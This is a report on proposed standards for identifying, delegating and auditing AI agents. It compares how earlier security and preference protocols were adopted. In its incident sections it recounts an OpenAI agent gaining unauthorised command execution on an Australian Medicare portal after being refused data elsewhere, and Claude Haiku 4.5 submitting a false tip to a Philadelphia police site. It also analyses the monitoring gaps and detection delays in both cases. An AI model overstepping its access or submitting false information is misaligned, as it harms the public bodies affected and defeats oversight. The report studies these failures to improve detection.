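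Thomas Hardjono asked in Vienna whether the agentproto framework would include ownership mechanisms "to designate legal liabilities", and said that the American Bar Association was interested. He also asked about agents on self-contained hardware, such as autonomous medical robots. If one of these injured a patient, the hospital, the manufacturer and the developer of the model might all be liable. The patient's lawyer could use an ownership field to find out whom to contact first, but a court would still have to decide who was at fault.

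### What the records reveal about people

A trail detailed enough for an auditor also contains a lot of private information. Ana's would include her request, extracts from her calendar, her destination and perhaps the model's reasoning about her. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want transparency logs to have the option of holding only a hash of a conversation, with the text stored elsewhere under tighter control. The text can then be deleted even though the log can't be. But the hash still reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time.

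A trace identifier that links Ana's calendar to her ticket also lets the services involved connect her activities. The railway can see every earlier participant in the delegation chain, and the parent identifiers show how the task was organised. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that companies already use similar tracing data to profile accounts and that attackers use it for reconnaissance.

They suggest encrypting the identifiers so that only chosen auditors can read them, or using a different identifier for each service. A company could also replace the chain with a meaningless code whenever a request leaves its systems, and keep the key to the code in its own audit store. This would hide Ana's identity from the railway, but an investigation of agents.example would then depend on a file that only agents.example had.

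### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages released to parliament. The internal agent was researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to the Medicare portal and found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file, and that there was no evidence it had seen patient records.

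| Interval | Length | What might have shortened it |
|---|---:|---|
| Breach on 19 June to OpenAI's internal report, written by 12 August | Up to 54 days | An automatic alert on the agent's actions |
| Internal report to OpenAI's email on 10 September | At least 29 days | A decision to report early findings |
| Email to its discovery on 11 September | 35.5 hours | A monitored inbox or a named contact |
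| Discovery to confirmation on 15 September | 4 days | Exact times and copies of the requests |
| Confirmation to the agency's first contact with OpenAI on 22 September | 7 days | A decision to call |

The last date comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian.

The logs that AIMS requires would have been little help at the portal, because they cover authorization decisions about authenticated agents, and this agent got in without authentication or authorization. If OpenAI had signed all the traffic from its test agents, the portal's ordinary request log would have shown where the intruder came from. But Services Australia seems not to have noticed the intrusion until the email arrived, so it would have had no reason to check the log before then.

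OpenAI was in a better position to detect the breach. It evidently had records, because its security team found the incident in a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. The most useful records would have linked the resource accessed and the action requested to the original instruction. An agent that is refused data by one government site and then runs commands on another is doing something very different from researching medical spending. The AIMS draft recommends monitoring for unexpected sequences of actions but doesn't require it. Retention also mattered, because a company that deleted logs after 30 days could have complied with the draft and had nothing left to review in August.

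The next 29 days of delay were organisational, because OpenAI already knew which agent was involved and what it had done. According to Bot Mutiny, the company wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a full account, and later accepted that it should have shared early findings sooner. A legal deadline for reporting might have shortened this delay, but no audit field could have. There were also delays on the Australian side. The email went to an address for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent.

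OpenAI settled the question of attribution in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), where it apologised and acknowledged that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation. The legal position is less clear. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, an article by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, discusses how Australia's criminal and privacy laws may apply when an AI system gains access without a person directing it.

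### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune, 2026) reported that the site had marked the tip as spam, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". On 9 October, Anthropic described a wider set of such cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It judged their impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

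This agent didn't need to break in because the tip form was open to anyone, so there was no token to check and no permission to record. A record of the agent's actions would have been enough to reveal the problem if Anthropic had been monitoring it. Web requests that submit a form normally use the POST method, while those that only fetch a page use GET. A company can therefore automatically flag every form a test agent sends to an outside website and have a person compare it with the agent's instructions. That could cut detection time from weeks to hours. Once someone at the company knew about the tip, telling the police was an organisational matter, as it was in the Medicare case.

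The police could have traced the tip themselves if the request had carried a signature with Anthropic's domain. Demanding identification from everybody would be a bad idea for a tip site, since people with information about a murder may be afraid to give their names. Signed requests identify the program without requiring human visitors to identify themselves. They would have helped here only if Anthropic had signed traffic from its internal agents as well as from its public products.

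## What got earlier security protocols adopted?

Like most earlier security protocols, the drafts on agent identity, delegation and audit depend on companies choosing to use them. Some of the earlier protocols spread across most of the web within a few years, while others still protect only a small part of the Internet after two decades. The difference depended less on the cryptography than on who had to do the work and what they got in return.

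### TLS 1.3

TLS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. Version 1.2 dates from August 2008. Rescorla presented a wishlist for its successor in August 2013, according to Cloudflare's *A Detailed Look at RFC 8446 (a.k.a. TLS 1.3)*. The aims included opening connections faster, encrypting more of the opening exchange and removing outdated features. The IETF began drafting in April 2014 and approved the 28th draft in March 2018 (TechTarget, 2018). It published *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2018) on 10 August, four years and four months after drafting began.

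Researchers had often found flaws in earlier versions of TLS after millions of people were using them, but they analysed TLS 1.3 while it was still a draft. In 2016, Cas Cremers and colleagues built a mathematical model of the tenth draft and searched it for attacks with a program called Tamarin. When they added a planned feature that let a client prove its identity later in the connection, they found a way for an attacker to impersonate the client. The TLS working group fixed the problem before publishing the standard.

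Middleboxes, devices such as firewalls that inspect traffic between a user and a site, caused a more practical problem. TLS lets two computers agree on the newest version they both support, but some middleboxes dropped any connection that looked unfamiliar. In February 2017, Google disabled TLS 1.3 in Chrome after filters made by Blue Coat cut users off. The group eventually made TLS 1.3 look like TLS 1.2 by putting the old version number in the usual place in the opening message and the real one in an extension that older devices ignore.

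The fiercest argument over TLS 1.3 was about data centres. With an older method of key exchange, a bank that held its server's private key could record encrypted traffic and decrypt it later to investigate fraud or faults. TLS 1.3 replaced that method with temporary keys, which stop a thief who steals the server's long-term key from reading old traffic but also stop the bank's monitoring equipment from doing so. Banks objected in September 2016, more than two years into the work. Other participants then proposed ways to restore this kind of decryption, but none won consensus. The IETF approved the standard despite what The SSL Store's *The IETF has FINALLY published TLS 1.3 as RFC 8446* (2018) calls the banking industry's last-minute concerns. Later that year ETSI, a European standards body, gave the objectors a standard by publishing a variant for data centres.

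Firefox already supported TLS 1.3 on the day it was published, according to Mozilla's *TLS 1.3 Published*, and IETF's *TLS 1.3* (2019) describes rapid growth over the following year. By June 2025, 75.3% of about 150,000 leading websites supported it, according to SSL Pulse survey figures quoted in SSL Insights (2026). All of them also still supported version 1.2. This fallback made the upgrade easy, because a site could switch on the new version without losing visitors with old browsers.

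### OAuth 2.0

OAuth 2.0 took about two and a half years, from a working group draft in April 2010 to publication in October 2012. Its lead editor, Eran Hammer, resigned in July 2012 and withdrew from the document. Hammer complained that makers of business software had turned a protocol for web developers into a loose framework with too many options, and also objected to the loss of signatures. OAuth 1.0 clients normally signed each request, whereas anyone who copies an ordinary OAuth 2.0 token can use it. Dick Hardt finished the editing, and the published text includes a warning that it was "likely to produce a wide range of non-interoperable implementations".

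OAuth spread anyway. Facebook built its new developer interface on an early draft in April 2010, and other large platforms followed. Developers who wanted Facebook's data had to use its login system, and a plain token was easier to handle than a signature. Nobody has a good figure for OAuth's overall share, because outsiders can't scan the Internet for it as they can for TLS, but MCP's reliance on it shows how established it is.

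The security work on OAuth 2.0 came later. In 2016, Daniel Fett, Ralf Küsters and Guido Schmitz published a formal analysis of the protocol that found four attacks. One let a dishonest login provider trick a client into giving it a code from an honest provider. The IETF published its consolidated security advice, RFC 9700, in January 2025, more than twelve years after the original standard. RFC 9700 forbids a method in that standard that let a client collect the user's password, a practice OAuth was meant to end.

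### WebAuthn

The FIDO Alliance had already designed much of WebAuthn when it submitted the work to the W3C in November 2015. The W3C made WebAuthn a Recommendation on 4 March 2019. With WebAuthn, a person's phone, computer or security key creates a separate key pair for each website. When the person logs in, the device signs a fresh challenge, and the browser includes the site's address in the signed data. A fake bank site can't use that signed data to log in to the real bank, because it contains the fake site's address.

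One lasting argument was about attestation, here meaning a signed statement of a device's make or model. An employer may want to accept only approved security keys, but a public website could use the same feature to turn away devices it doesn't recognise. The W3C made attestation optional and included measures to stop sites from using it to track people.

The main browsers supported WebAuthn by the time it became a standard, but ordinary users had little reason to switch. A person who lost a device could also lose the key stored on it. In May 2022, Apple, Google and Microsoft committed to passkeys that work across a user's devices. The FIDO Alliance estimated in December 2024 that people could use passkeys with more than 15 billion accounts. Many of those account holders presumably still type a password instead.

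### DNSSEC

The domain name system translates a name such as railway.example into a server's address. DNSSEC adds signatures to the answers so that a resolver, the server that looks up names for users, can detect a forgery. Each domain signs its own records, and its parent, such as .com, publishes a fingerprint of the domain's key in a DS record. The chain of signatures ends at the root of the system.

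Work on DNSSEC began at an IETF meeting in November 1993, and the first standard followed in January 1997. The early design required a parent domain and its subdomains to exchange so much data whenever a key changed that it would have been unworkable for a domain as large as .com. The IETF published the present design in March 2005. There was also a dispute over privacy, because anyone could use the signed records to list every name in a domain. An extension in 2008 made such listing harder.

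The operators of the root signed it in 2010 and first replaced its main key in 2018, according to Verisign's *2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026). They had planned the change for October 2017 but had confusing data about which resolvers were ready. The next replacement was on 11 October 2026. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, announced that this change went to plan but affected some systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026).

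APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) reports that DNSSEC validation, in which resolvers check the signatures, reached 36% in 2025, but only 7% of domains had a complete link to their parent zone. DNSSEC protects a user only when the domain has that link and the user's resolver validates. In Cloudflare's data, TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) found that 9.9% of queries went to signed domains, but resolvers validated only 0.57% end to end.

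The main obstacle to DNSSEC is its setup, not a lack of support at registries. *Securing the Web with HSTS-Enforced* (2026) reports that all 2,820 ICANN-accredited registrars support DNSSEC, as do 93.7% of top-level domains. But the domain's owner often has to copy data from one company's website to another's, and a mistake can make the domain unreachable for everyone whose resolver checks signatures. An older count in *Mind the Gap* (2025) found keys at 268,061 of 3.9 million popular domains, but only 203,395 had the DS records that resolvers need to verify those keys. If these counts are right (some of the raw data is missing), at least 64,000 domains were partly set up and had no protection.

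Several national registries, including the Czech, Swedish and Swiss ones, already let software update the DS record automatically. But automatic updates for .com and other generic domains need ICANN's approval first, and .com alone accounts for 42% of all domains. The IETF has published guidance intended to help win that approval. It recommends rejecting any update that would break validation, and letting cached copies of a new DS record expire within 5 to 15 minutes so that the owner can quickly undo a mistake.

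TLS also reduces the need for DNSSEC. HSTS-Enforced reports that about 92% of web visits use HTTPS, and a browser that receives a forged address will normally reject the impostor's certificate. DNSSEC therefore gives a website owner a modest extra benefit, and it adds another risk of the site going offline.

### STIR/SHAKEN

STIR/SHAKEN is a system for signing telephone calls. An IETF group formed in 2013 wrote the signature format, STIR, and published it in February 2018. The American industry body ATIS worked with the SIP Forum on SHAKEN, the rules for using it. In the TRACED Act of 2019, Congress required carriers to deploy both, and large carriers had until 30 June 2021.

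The carrier that puts a call on the network signs the caller's number and one of three attestation levels. Level A means the carrier knows the customer and has verified the customer's right to the number. Level B means it knows only the customer, and level C generally means it can vouch for neither. The receiving carrier checks the signature and may use the level to decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

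Signatures travel only over Internet-based networks, so a call that crosses an older circuit loses its signature. According to *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023), carriers signed nearly 70% of outgoing Internet calls, but only 15–24% of calls arrived with a valid signature. In TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), that share had risen to 54.8% among the carriers covered, the highest TransNexus had recorded. TNS (2026), which sells call analysis, found signatures on 85% of traffic between the largest carriers in 2025, but on only 17.5% of traffic between smaller ones, many of which still use old switches.

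There is still no agreement on what a carrier must know before it claims level A. The ATIS standard lets each carrier set its own policy on what gives a customer a "legitimate right" to use a number. The US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), proposed stricter rules in May 2026. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) cites Lingo Telecom, a carrier that relied on a customer's own assurance about its numbers and gave level A to 3,978 robocalls with a faked voice of President Biden.

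### The cases compared

| Protocol | From first work to standard | Main dispute | Adoption | What drove it or held it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.3 | April 2014 to August 2018 | Passive decryption in data centres | 75.3% of leading websites (June 2025) | Browser makers and hosting companies; faster connections; fallback to version 1.2 |
| OAuth 2.0 | April 2010 to October 2012; consolidated security practice in January 2025 | Signatures, and how many options to allow | No reliable share; required by MCP's authorization profile (2026) | Large platforms made developers use it |
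| WebAuthn | Submitted to the W3C in November 2015; Recommendation in March 2019 | Device attestation and privacy | Available for more than 15 billion accounts (2024) | Browser and phone makers built it in |
| DNSSEC | November 1993 to January 1997; redesigned by March 2005 | Workable key management; exposure of domain names | 36% validation, 7% complete links (2025) | Difficult setup, risk of outages, little visible benefit |
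| STIR/SHAKEN | 2013 to February 2018 | What a carrier must check before vouching for a number | 54.8% of calls arrive signed (August 2026, one vendor's customers) | US law; old networks and carriers' incentives held it back |

These times aren't fully comparable, since the FIDO Alliance did much of its work before going to the W3C. Still, a group starting now will probably take years. DAWN received its charter in October 2026. Its protocol would appear in spring 2029 at the pace of OAuth 2.0, or in early 2031 at the pace of TLS 1.3.

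Companies may not wait that long. Facebook used OAuth 2.0 two and a half years before the IETF published it, and browser makers tested TLS 1.3 while the IETF was still changing it. The browser tests exposed the middlebox problem in time to fix it, but early use of OAuth made its design hard to change before researchers had studied it closely. Developers already use MCP and A2A widely, so agent protocols are closer to OAuth's position.

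### Who paid, and who gained first

A website that turned on TLS 1.3 gave its visitors faster connections, often with just a software update. OAuth could benefit a platform and the developers who used it without anyone else taking part. A bank that adopts WebAuthn protects its customers from fake login pages, and browser makers have already paid for most of the software.

With DNSSEC, the domain's owner does the work and bears the risk, while the benefit depends on resolvers that other companies run. Financial incentives can change this. The Swedish and Dutch registries gave registrars a discount for signed domains, and both countries now have an unusually high share of signed domains. The incentives are worse for STIR/SHAKEN, because the carrier that has to vet the caller also earns money from the call. Numeracle, a company that verifies callers, told the FCC that carriers earn by "traffic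 volume, not traffic integrity".

Agent protocols differ in how many parties must adopt them before they are useful. A bank can follow the AIMS draft for agents on its own computers and benefit as soon as its systems check the credentials. An access token needs support from only the agent, the service and an authorization server they both trust. Both approaches compete with static API keys, which are less secure but already work. DNSSEC faces similar competition because most of the web already uses HTTPS.

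Web Bot Auth partly resembles DNSSEC, because an agent that signs its requests gains nothing from a site that doesn't check them. But an ordinary web server ignores headers it doesn't recognise, so signing is unlikely to take the agent offline. One content delivery network can also start checking signatures for many sites at once.

Audit trails across companies look most like STIR/SHAKEN. Suppose the travel agent and the railway keep full records of Ana's purchase but the fare agent's company keeps none. The auditor can see that she asked for the 15th and got a ticket for the 16th, but may not be able to tell where the date changed. A company has less reason to take part if it has something to hide. The comparison isn't exact, since a phone signature disappears on an old circuit whatever the carrier intends, while software companies could add a trace identifier fairly cheaply if they wanted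 to.

### What gatekeepers could force

Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla make the browsers that most people use and can change them with an automatic update. Their influence shows in the move to encryption that should withstand quantum computers. Cloudflare found that support for it among clients connecting to its network rose from under 3% at the start of 2024 to over 60% in February 2026. F5, a network security company, found support at only 8.6% of the top million websites. The two measures differ, and F5's may be older, but millions of site operators can't move as quickly as a few browser makers.

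Because these methods require TLS 1.3, they also give sites a reason to abandon version 1.2. The testing service How's My SSL? will rate clients using version 1.2 as "Bad" from 14 December, according to its *TLS 1.3, 1.2, and post-quantum ranking changes* (2026). A poor rating doesn't force anyone to upgrade, but an administrator may have to explain it to a manager.

Gatekeepers can also delay a protocol. ICANN's approval process keeps automated DNSSEC out of .com, and a few middlebox makers forced the designers of TLS 1.3 to make it look like TLS 1.2.

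OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could quickly raise the share of signed agent requests by signing the traffic of their own products. Cloudflare could encourage signing by giving signed bots easier access. Neither measure would reach every agent, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it inside software that signs nothing. Unwanted traffic may move to such software, as seems to have happened with robocalls. TNS's *Mind the STIR/SHAKEN Gap* (2023) reports that only 2% of unwanted robocalls came from the seven largest US carriers in the first half of 2023, down from 8% a year earlier. Total call volume didn't fall correspondingly, so much of the traffic had probably moved to smaller carriers.

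A browser maker can also check whether a website meets its requirements. Chrome can refuse a connection that uses an old version of TLS, because the first messages show which version is in use. Cloudflare can likewise refuse a request with an invalid signature, but it can't tell whether the agent asked Ana before buying a non-refundable ticket.

### Whether identity reduced abuse

STIR/SHAKEN provides the most direct evidence, and it is discouraging. Americans received about 50 to 55 billion robocalls a year in the five years to 2025, including 52.5 billion in 2025, according to YouMail figures in Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*. The total fell to 48.7 billion in the twelve months to June 2026, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026). YouMail sells a blocking app, and its counts include wanted calls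 such as appointment reminders.

Complaint data show a different pattern. The FCC received 906,622 informal complaints about robocalls from 2020 to 2024, which In Compliance's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* describes as a significant decrease. But complaints about unwanted calls to the national Do Not Call Registry rose by about 26% in 2025, according to KSL's *Utah spam call complaints surge after years of declines*. People may also complain less because they have given up, or because their phones now silence unknown numbers. Neither series isolates the effect of signatures, but a large and lasting fall after the 2021 deadline would probably be visible in the data.

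*Robocalls* (Nassar et al., 2026) cites two explanations from earlier research: the system can't fully authenticate calls from abroad or calls that cross older circuits, and robocallers have adapted to both gaps. False attestations are another problem. According to evidence submitted to the FCC, 48% of illegal calls had level A attestations. The level is still somewhat informative, since robocalls made up 1.6% of calls signed at level A and 7.8% of those signed at level C in TransNexus's data for August 2026. But the ten carriers with the highest proportion of robocalls gave level A to 71% of the calls they signed.

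Signatures did help investigators find where calls came from. ZipDX, a conferencing company that tracks robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed. The FCC's database lists 10,872 providers, so the problem is fairly concentrated. Yet consumer advocates described a carrier, SK Teleco, whose partners kept passing on its scam calls after repeated traces had led back to it, even though they had enough information to stop.

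WebAuthn's record on phishing is much better. Google told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that attackers had not successfully phished any of its more than 85,000 employees since early 2017, when it began requiring security keys based on an earlier FIDO standard. Phishing depends on impersonation, whereas a robocaller can do harm from a number it has the right to use. The company that stood to lose from a false login also checked the signature itself, so it didn't have to rely on anyone else's assessment of the person logging in.

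Web Bot Auth is closer to WebAuthn in how it checks identity, because a site gets the key from the agent's own domain. It should be good at preventing one company's bot from posing as another's. In several other agent proposals, someone vouches for the agent, as carriers do for callers. An anchor endorses anonymous bots, a hosting platform vouches for its customers' agents, and a W3C community group plans levels of trust for registered agents. If a registry earns a fee for each agent it approves and sets its own requirements for the top level, it will have much the same incentive as a carrier that sells level A attestations.

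Signed requests would be more useful against accidents like the 2026 incidents than against determined fraudsters. Robocallers deliberately hide what they are doing, but OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents were involved in those incidents, wanted to avoid the harm.

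## Have standards that ask software to respect people's wishes worked?

The closest precedents for a norm for agent behavior are signals that people or websites use to state a wish, relying on other people's software to respect it. The oldest is robots.txt, from 1994, and the newest comes from AIPREF, the IETF group working on publishers' preferences about AI.

### Robots.txt

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically, for example to build a search index. In 1994, the software engineer Martijn Koster proposed that each website publish a file called robots.txt listing the pages that crawlers should leave alone. A short one might look like this:

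```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /private/
```

The first rule asks GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, to stay away from the whole site. The second asks all other crawlers to avoid one folder. Crawler developers adopted the format informally, and the IETF did not publish it until September 2022, as RFC 9309. RFC 9309 states that the rules are not a form of access control. By then, search engines had mostly followed them for years, presumably because they needed websites' goodwill and a site could block a crawler that misbehaved.

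AI companies gave websites a new reason to use the file. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* summarises earlier research by Longpre and colleagues, who found that the sites behind widely used training datasets rapidly added restrictions over 2023 and 2024. These sites restricted OpenAI's crawlers more often than other developers'.

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim et al., 2025) is the most careful test of whether crawlers obey robots.txt. Kim and colleagues changed the files on their own institution's servers in stages, from a request to slow down to a ban on the whole site. Over 40 days, they followed 130 bots that identified themselves. To measure compliance with the total ban, they divided each bot's requests for robots.txt by all its requests. A bot that requests only the file scores 1, while one that requests it once and then fetches nine pages scores 0.1.

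Compliance fell as the instructions became stricter. Crawlers that collect data for search engine optimisation obeyed most often, with AI assistants and AI search crawlers close behind. Amazonbot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and OpenAI's GPTBot made notable efforts to follow every instruction, which was better than Kim and colleagues had expected from press reports. However, AI search crawlers rarely checked the file, so some of their compliance may have been accidental. A bot that visits once a day obeys a request to slow down whether or not it has read the request. Some bots also appeared fewer than ten times, and a scraper that pretends to be an ordinary browser has no score under its own name.

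*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites an earlier test in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, also obeyed. The large companies' declared crawlers therefore seem to have a fairly good record.

A figure from 2026 looks much worse, but it doesn't show whether AI companies obeyed robots.txt. ScalePost, which measures AI traffic for publishers, counted about a billion requests in 30 days from crawlers run by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*). Only 0.15% were for robots.txt, but that is still 1.5 million requests, or roughly 1,000 a day for each of the 50 or so publisher properties. RFC 9309 lets a crawler reuse its copy of the file for a day, so the companies could have obeyed every rule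 with far fewer requests.

Koster's format wasn't designed for agents that act on one person's request. Sites mention some crawlers by name, including ChatGPT-User, which fetches a page in response to a request from someone using ChatGPT. Ana's agent likewise visits the railway's site because she sent it. A rule for programs that roam the web on their own may not be meant for these agents, but the file can express the difference only by naming each program.

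### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a header, "DNT: 1", that a browser added to its requests when the user didn't want to be tracked. The US Federal Trade Commission supported the idea in December 2010, Firefox added the header in early 2011, and the W3C formed a working group that September.

The header was simple, but the group couldn't agree on what a company that received it had to do. Advertisers were willing to stop choosing adverts based on someone's browsing, but wanted to keep collecting data for purposes such as market research. Privacy advocates wanted to stop most of the collection. The group also had to consider companies such as Facebook, which people visit deliberately but which also collect data about them through buttons on other sites. The main advertising trade body had walked out by the time the group defined tracking as collecting data about a person's activity across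 different contexts and keeping, using or sharing it outside the context it came from.

Microsoft made the dispute worse in May 2012 by announcing that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track header by default. The draft required the signal to reflect a user's own choice, so advertisers could argue that Microsoft's header was no evidence of what the user wanted. Roy Fielding, an editor of the specification, changed the Apache web server to discard the header when it came from that browser, but Apache later reversed the change. Yahoo announced in October 2012 that it would ignore Internet Explorer's signals, and in 2014 it stopped honouring Do Not Track altogether.

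The advertisers had a point about consent, but they also had more to lose once the signal was on by default. A company loses little by respecting the wishes of the few people who search for a setting, but much more if a popular browser sends the same signal for everyone.

Microsoft stopped turning on Do Not Track by default in 2015. In January 2019, the W3C closed the group working on the standard without a Recommendation because too few companies had deployed it or planned to. Apple removed the Do Not Track header from Safari that year because trackers could use it to help tell browsers apart.

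### Global Privacy Control

In October 2020, a group of browser makers, publishers and researchers launched Global Privacy Control (GPC). Its header, "Sec-GPC: 1", is technically almost the same as Do Not Track's. But California already had a law that let residents stop a business from selling their personal data, and its regulations required businesses to accept a browser signal as a valid request. Because the legislature had defined a sale, GPC's designers didn't need advertisers to agree on what tracking meant.

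The law also gave companies a reason to comply. In August 2022, the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle a case brought by California's attorney general, partly over its failure to act on GPC. Investigators could see in a browser that Sephora's pages still sent data to advertising and analytics companies when the signal was turned on.

Colorado's rules address the question that divided the W3C group. A browser that comes with a device can't send the signal by default, but choosing a browser marketed for its privacy counts as a valid choice. About a dozen states now require businesses to honour such signals, and from January 2027 California will require browser makers to offer one. GPC still has little effect where no law refers to it. It mainly affects what data businesses pass on to others, not how they use the data they collect internally, which is harder to observe.

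### AIPREF's failed last call

Website owners can use robots.txt to ask a crawler not to fetch a page, but not to allow indexing of the page while refusing model training on it. They get around this by writing separate rules for GPTBot and for OAI-SearchBot, which OpenAI uses for search. That doesn't work for crawlers they have never heard of, or when a company uses the pages from one crawler for several purposes.

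The IESG approved AIPREF's charter on 7 January 2025, seven weeks after the group was first proposed, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. Under the charter, the group had until the end of August to send the IESG documents defining a vocabulary of AI uses, a way to attach preferences to content, and a method for reconciling conflicting preferences. The charter leaves out enforcement and auditing, so the group could define how a site makes a request but not how to check whether a company had followed it.

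Paul Keller of the think tank Open Future edits the vocabulary with Martin Thomson of Mozilla. Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) describes how the early agreement broke down. At a two-day meeting in London that July, participants were fairly comfortable with categories for training and search. They disagreed about "AI use", which would cover giving a page to a finished model as input. Publishers and their allies wanted this category because they expected to build businesses on such uses. Opponents thought it was so broad that a site could use it to object to almost anything a reader did with a page, including making it accessible to a disabled person. The preference would not be binding, but opponents feared lawmakers would later make it so.

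The editors kept the category for the Madrid meeting, and the argument moved to the mailing list. On 8 August, the chairs told the editors to remove it. The chairs saw no path to consensus on the category in the foreseeable future, but they expected agreement on the rest.

Many people had joined the IETF's AI Preferences working group since the spring, and its last call failed. In September, at the chairs' request, the area director moved both of the group's milestones to August 2026. In slides for the November meeting in Montreal, the chairs admitted that they had underestimated how strong the disagreements were, and said it was "currently unforeseeable" whether the group would meet the new date.

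### A smaller vocabulary

The group tried to make progress by removing and redefining terms.

| Date | Categories in the vocabulary |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Automated processing, AI training, generative AI training, AI use, search |
| August 2025 | Automated processing, AI training, generative AI training, search |
| November 2025 | Automated processing, foundation model production, AI output, search |
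| August 2026 | AI model training, search |

By March 2026, the chairs had removed many of the contentious terms and were aiming for a "Minimum Viable Product", according to minutes from the IETF. The next month, about 30 people met in Toronto, with others online, to work on what remained. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) show how much effort single words required. Participants cut "large" from the description of the models covered because nobody could say how large a model had to be to qualify. They also voted three to one to drop "verbatim" from the rule on search excerpts, so that a search engine could translate an excerpt or read it aloud.

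The group found training harder to define. One option covered only models designed for, or capable of, generating text or images. Some participants feared a "bait-and-switch", in which a company trains a model for another purpose and later uses it to generate text. Participants in the room strongly preferred a definition that covered any AI model. EDRLab, a digital publishing standards organisation that took part, left thinking that the group had reached consensus on this.

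Four months later, the text was narrower again. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines training as using content to change the learned parameters of a model "that is used to generate synthetic content". This partly deals with the bait-and-switch, since it depends on how a company uses the model and not on what it designed the model for. But the definition doesn't cover training a model that only filters spam. The search category covers applications that direct people to a page with a link and short excerpts, and excludes summaries. Under this category, a search company may train models on the page if it uses them only for search.

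The group also disagreed about acceptable reasons for ignoring a preference. A version from August 2025 listed several, such as safety, education, research and accessibility. In Toronto, a supporter of the list argued that cautious libraries and universities needed the reassurance, while an opponent thought writing exceptions went beyond the group's charter. The August 2026 draft has no such list. Keller and Thomson write that a recipient "has a choice whether to follow those preferences" and do not say how it should choose.

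They also placed a notice at the front that the contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS of the Working Group either in whole or part". The same notice had appeared in April, in Keller and Thomson (2026), in *AI Preference Vocabulary*. The parts of the work that resemble ordinary IETF business caused less trouble. A site that wants to appear in search but stay out of training could put the following in its robots.txt file, using the August labels and a rule from the IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025):

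```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, search=y
```

Software that reads this line marks each use as allowed, disallowed or unknown. If two statements conflict, the more restrictive one applies, but a contract between the parties can override both.

The group missed its August 2026 milestone. 日高's *「検索はOK、学習はNG」をrobots.txtに書く草案* (2026) describes a later version with three categories. AI観測ラボ's October guide, *検索には載せたい。でもAI学習には使わないで。IETFの「aipref」とは？* (2026), lists the uses under discussion as training, search and AI answers, so the most disputed subject, AI answers, had returned. On 4 November, former IETF chair Alissa Cooper reported in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) that the group had mostly agreed on search and was still adjusting the wording on training, while discussions about AI use remained contentious. The IETF meeting in San Francisco later that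 month probably did not settle the matter, and neither document appears to have reached the IESG by early December.

### Four companies pick their own signal

On 30 October, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a simpler signal. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic had submitted it to the IETF the same day as an individual draft (Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*). A site that wants to keep everything except its press kit out of AI training adds three lines to robots.txt:

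```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The signal looks like a rule for a crawler with an odd name, so existing software can already read it. By contrast, Google's software would discard the working group's "Content-Usage" line until Google adds support, because it ignores any line it doesn't recognise. The signal uses AIPREF's definition of training and doesn't cover search or AI answers.

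Microsoft will follow the signal from 1 February 2027, and Google plans to do so early that year, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic has begun work on it but has not given a date. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI calls it a "voluntary effort" and promises support "in the coming months". Meta has not committed to it.

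The companies interpret the three lines differently. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, explains that Google will treat them as a refusal of "Google-Extended", unless the site has set a separate rule for that. Google-Extended covers both training and grounding, in which a model consults web pages while it writes an answer. A site that objects only to training may therefore also disappear from answers in Google's Gemini app. Microsoft applies the same lines only to training and has a separate setting for grounding. Do Not Track had a similar problem because there was no shared account of what its signal required.

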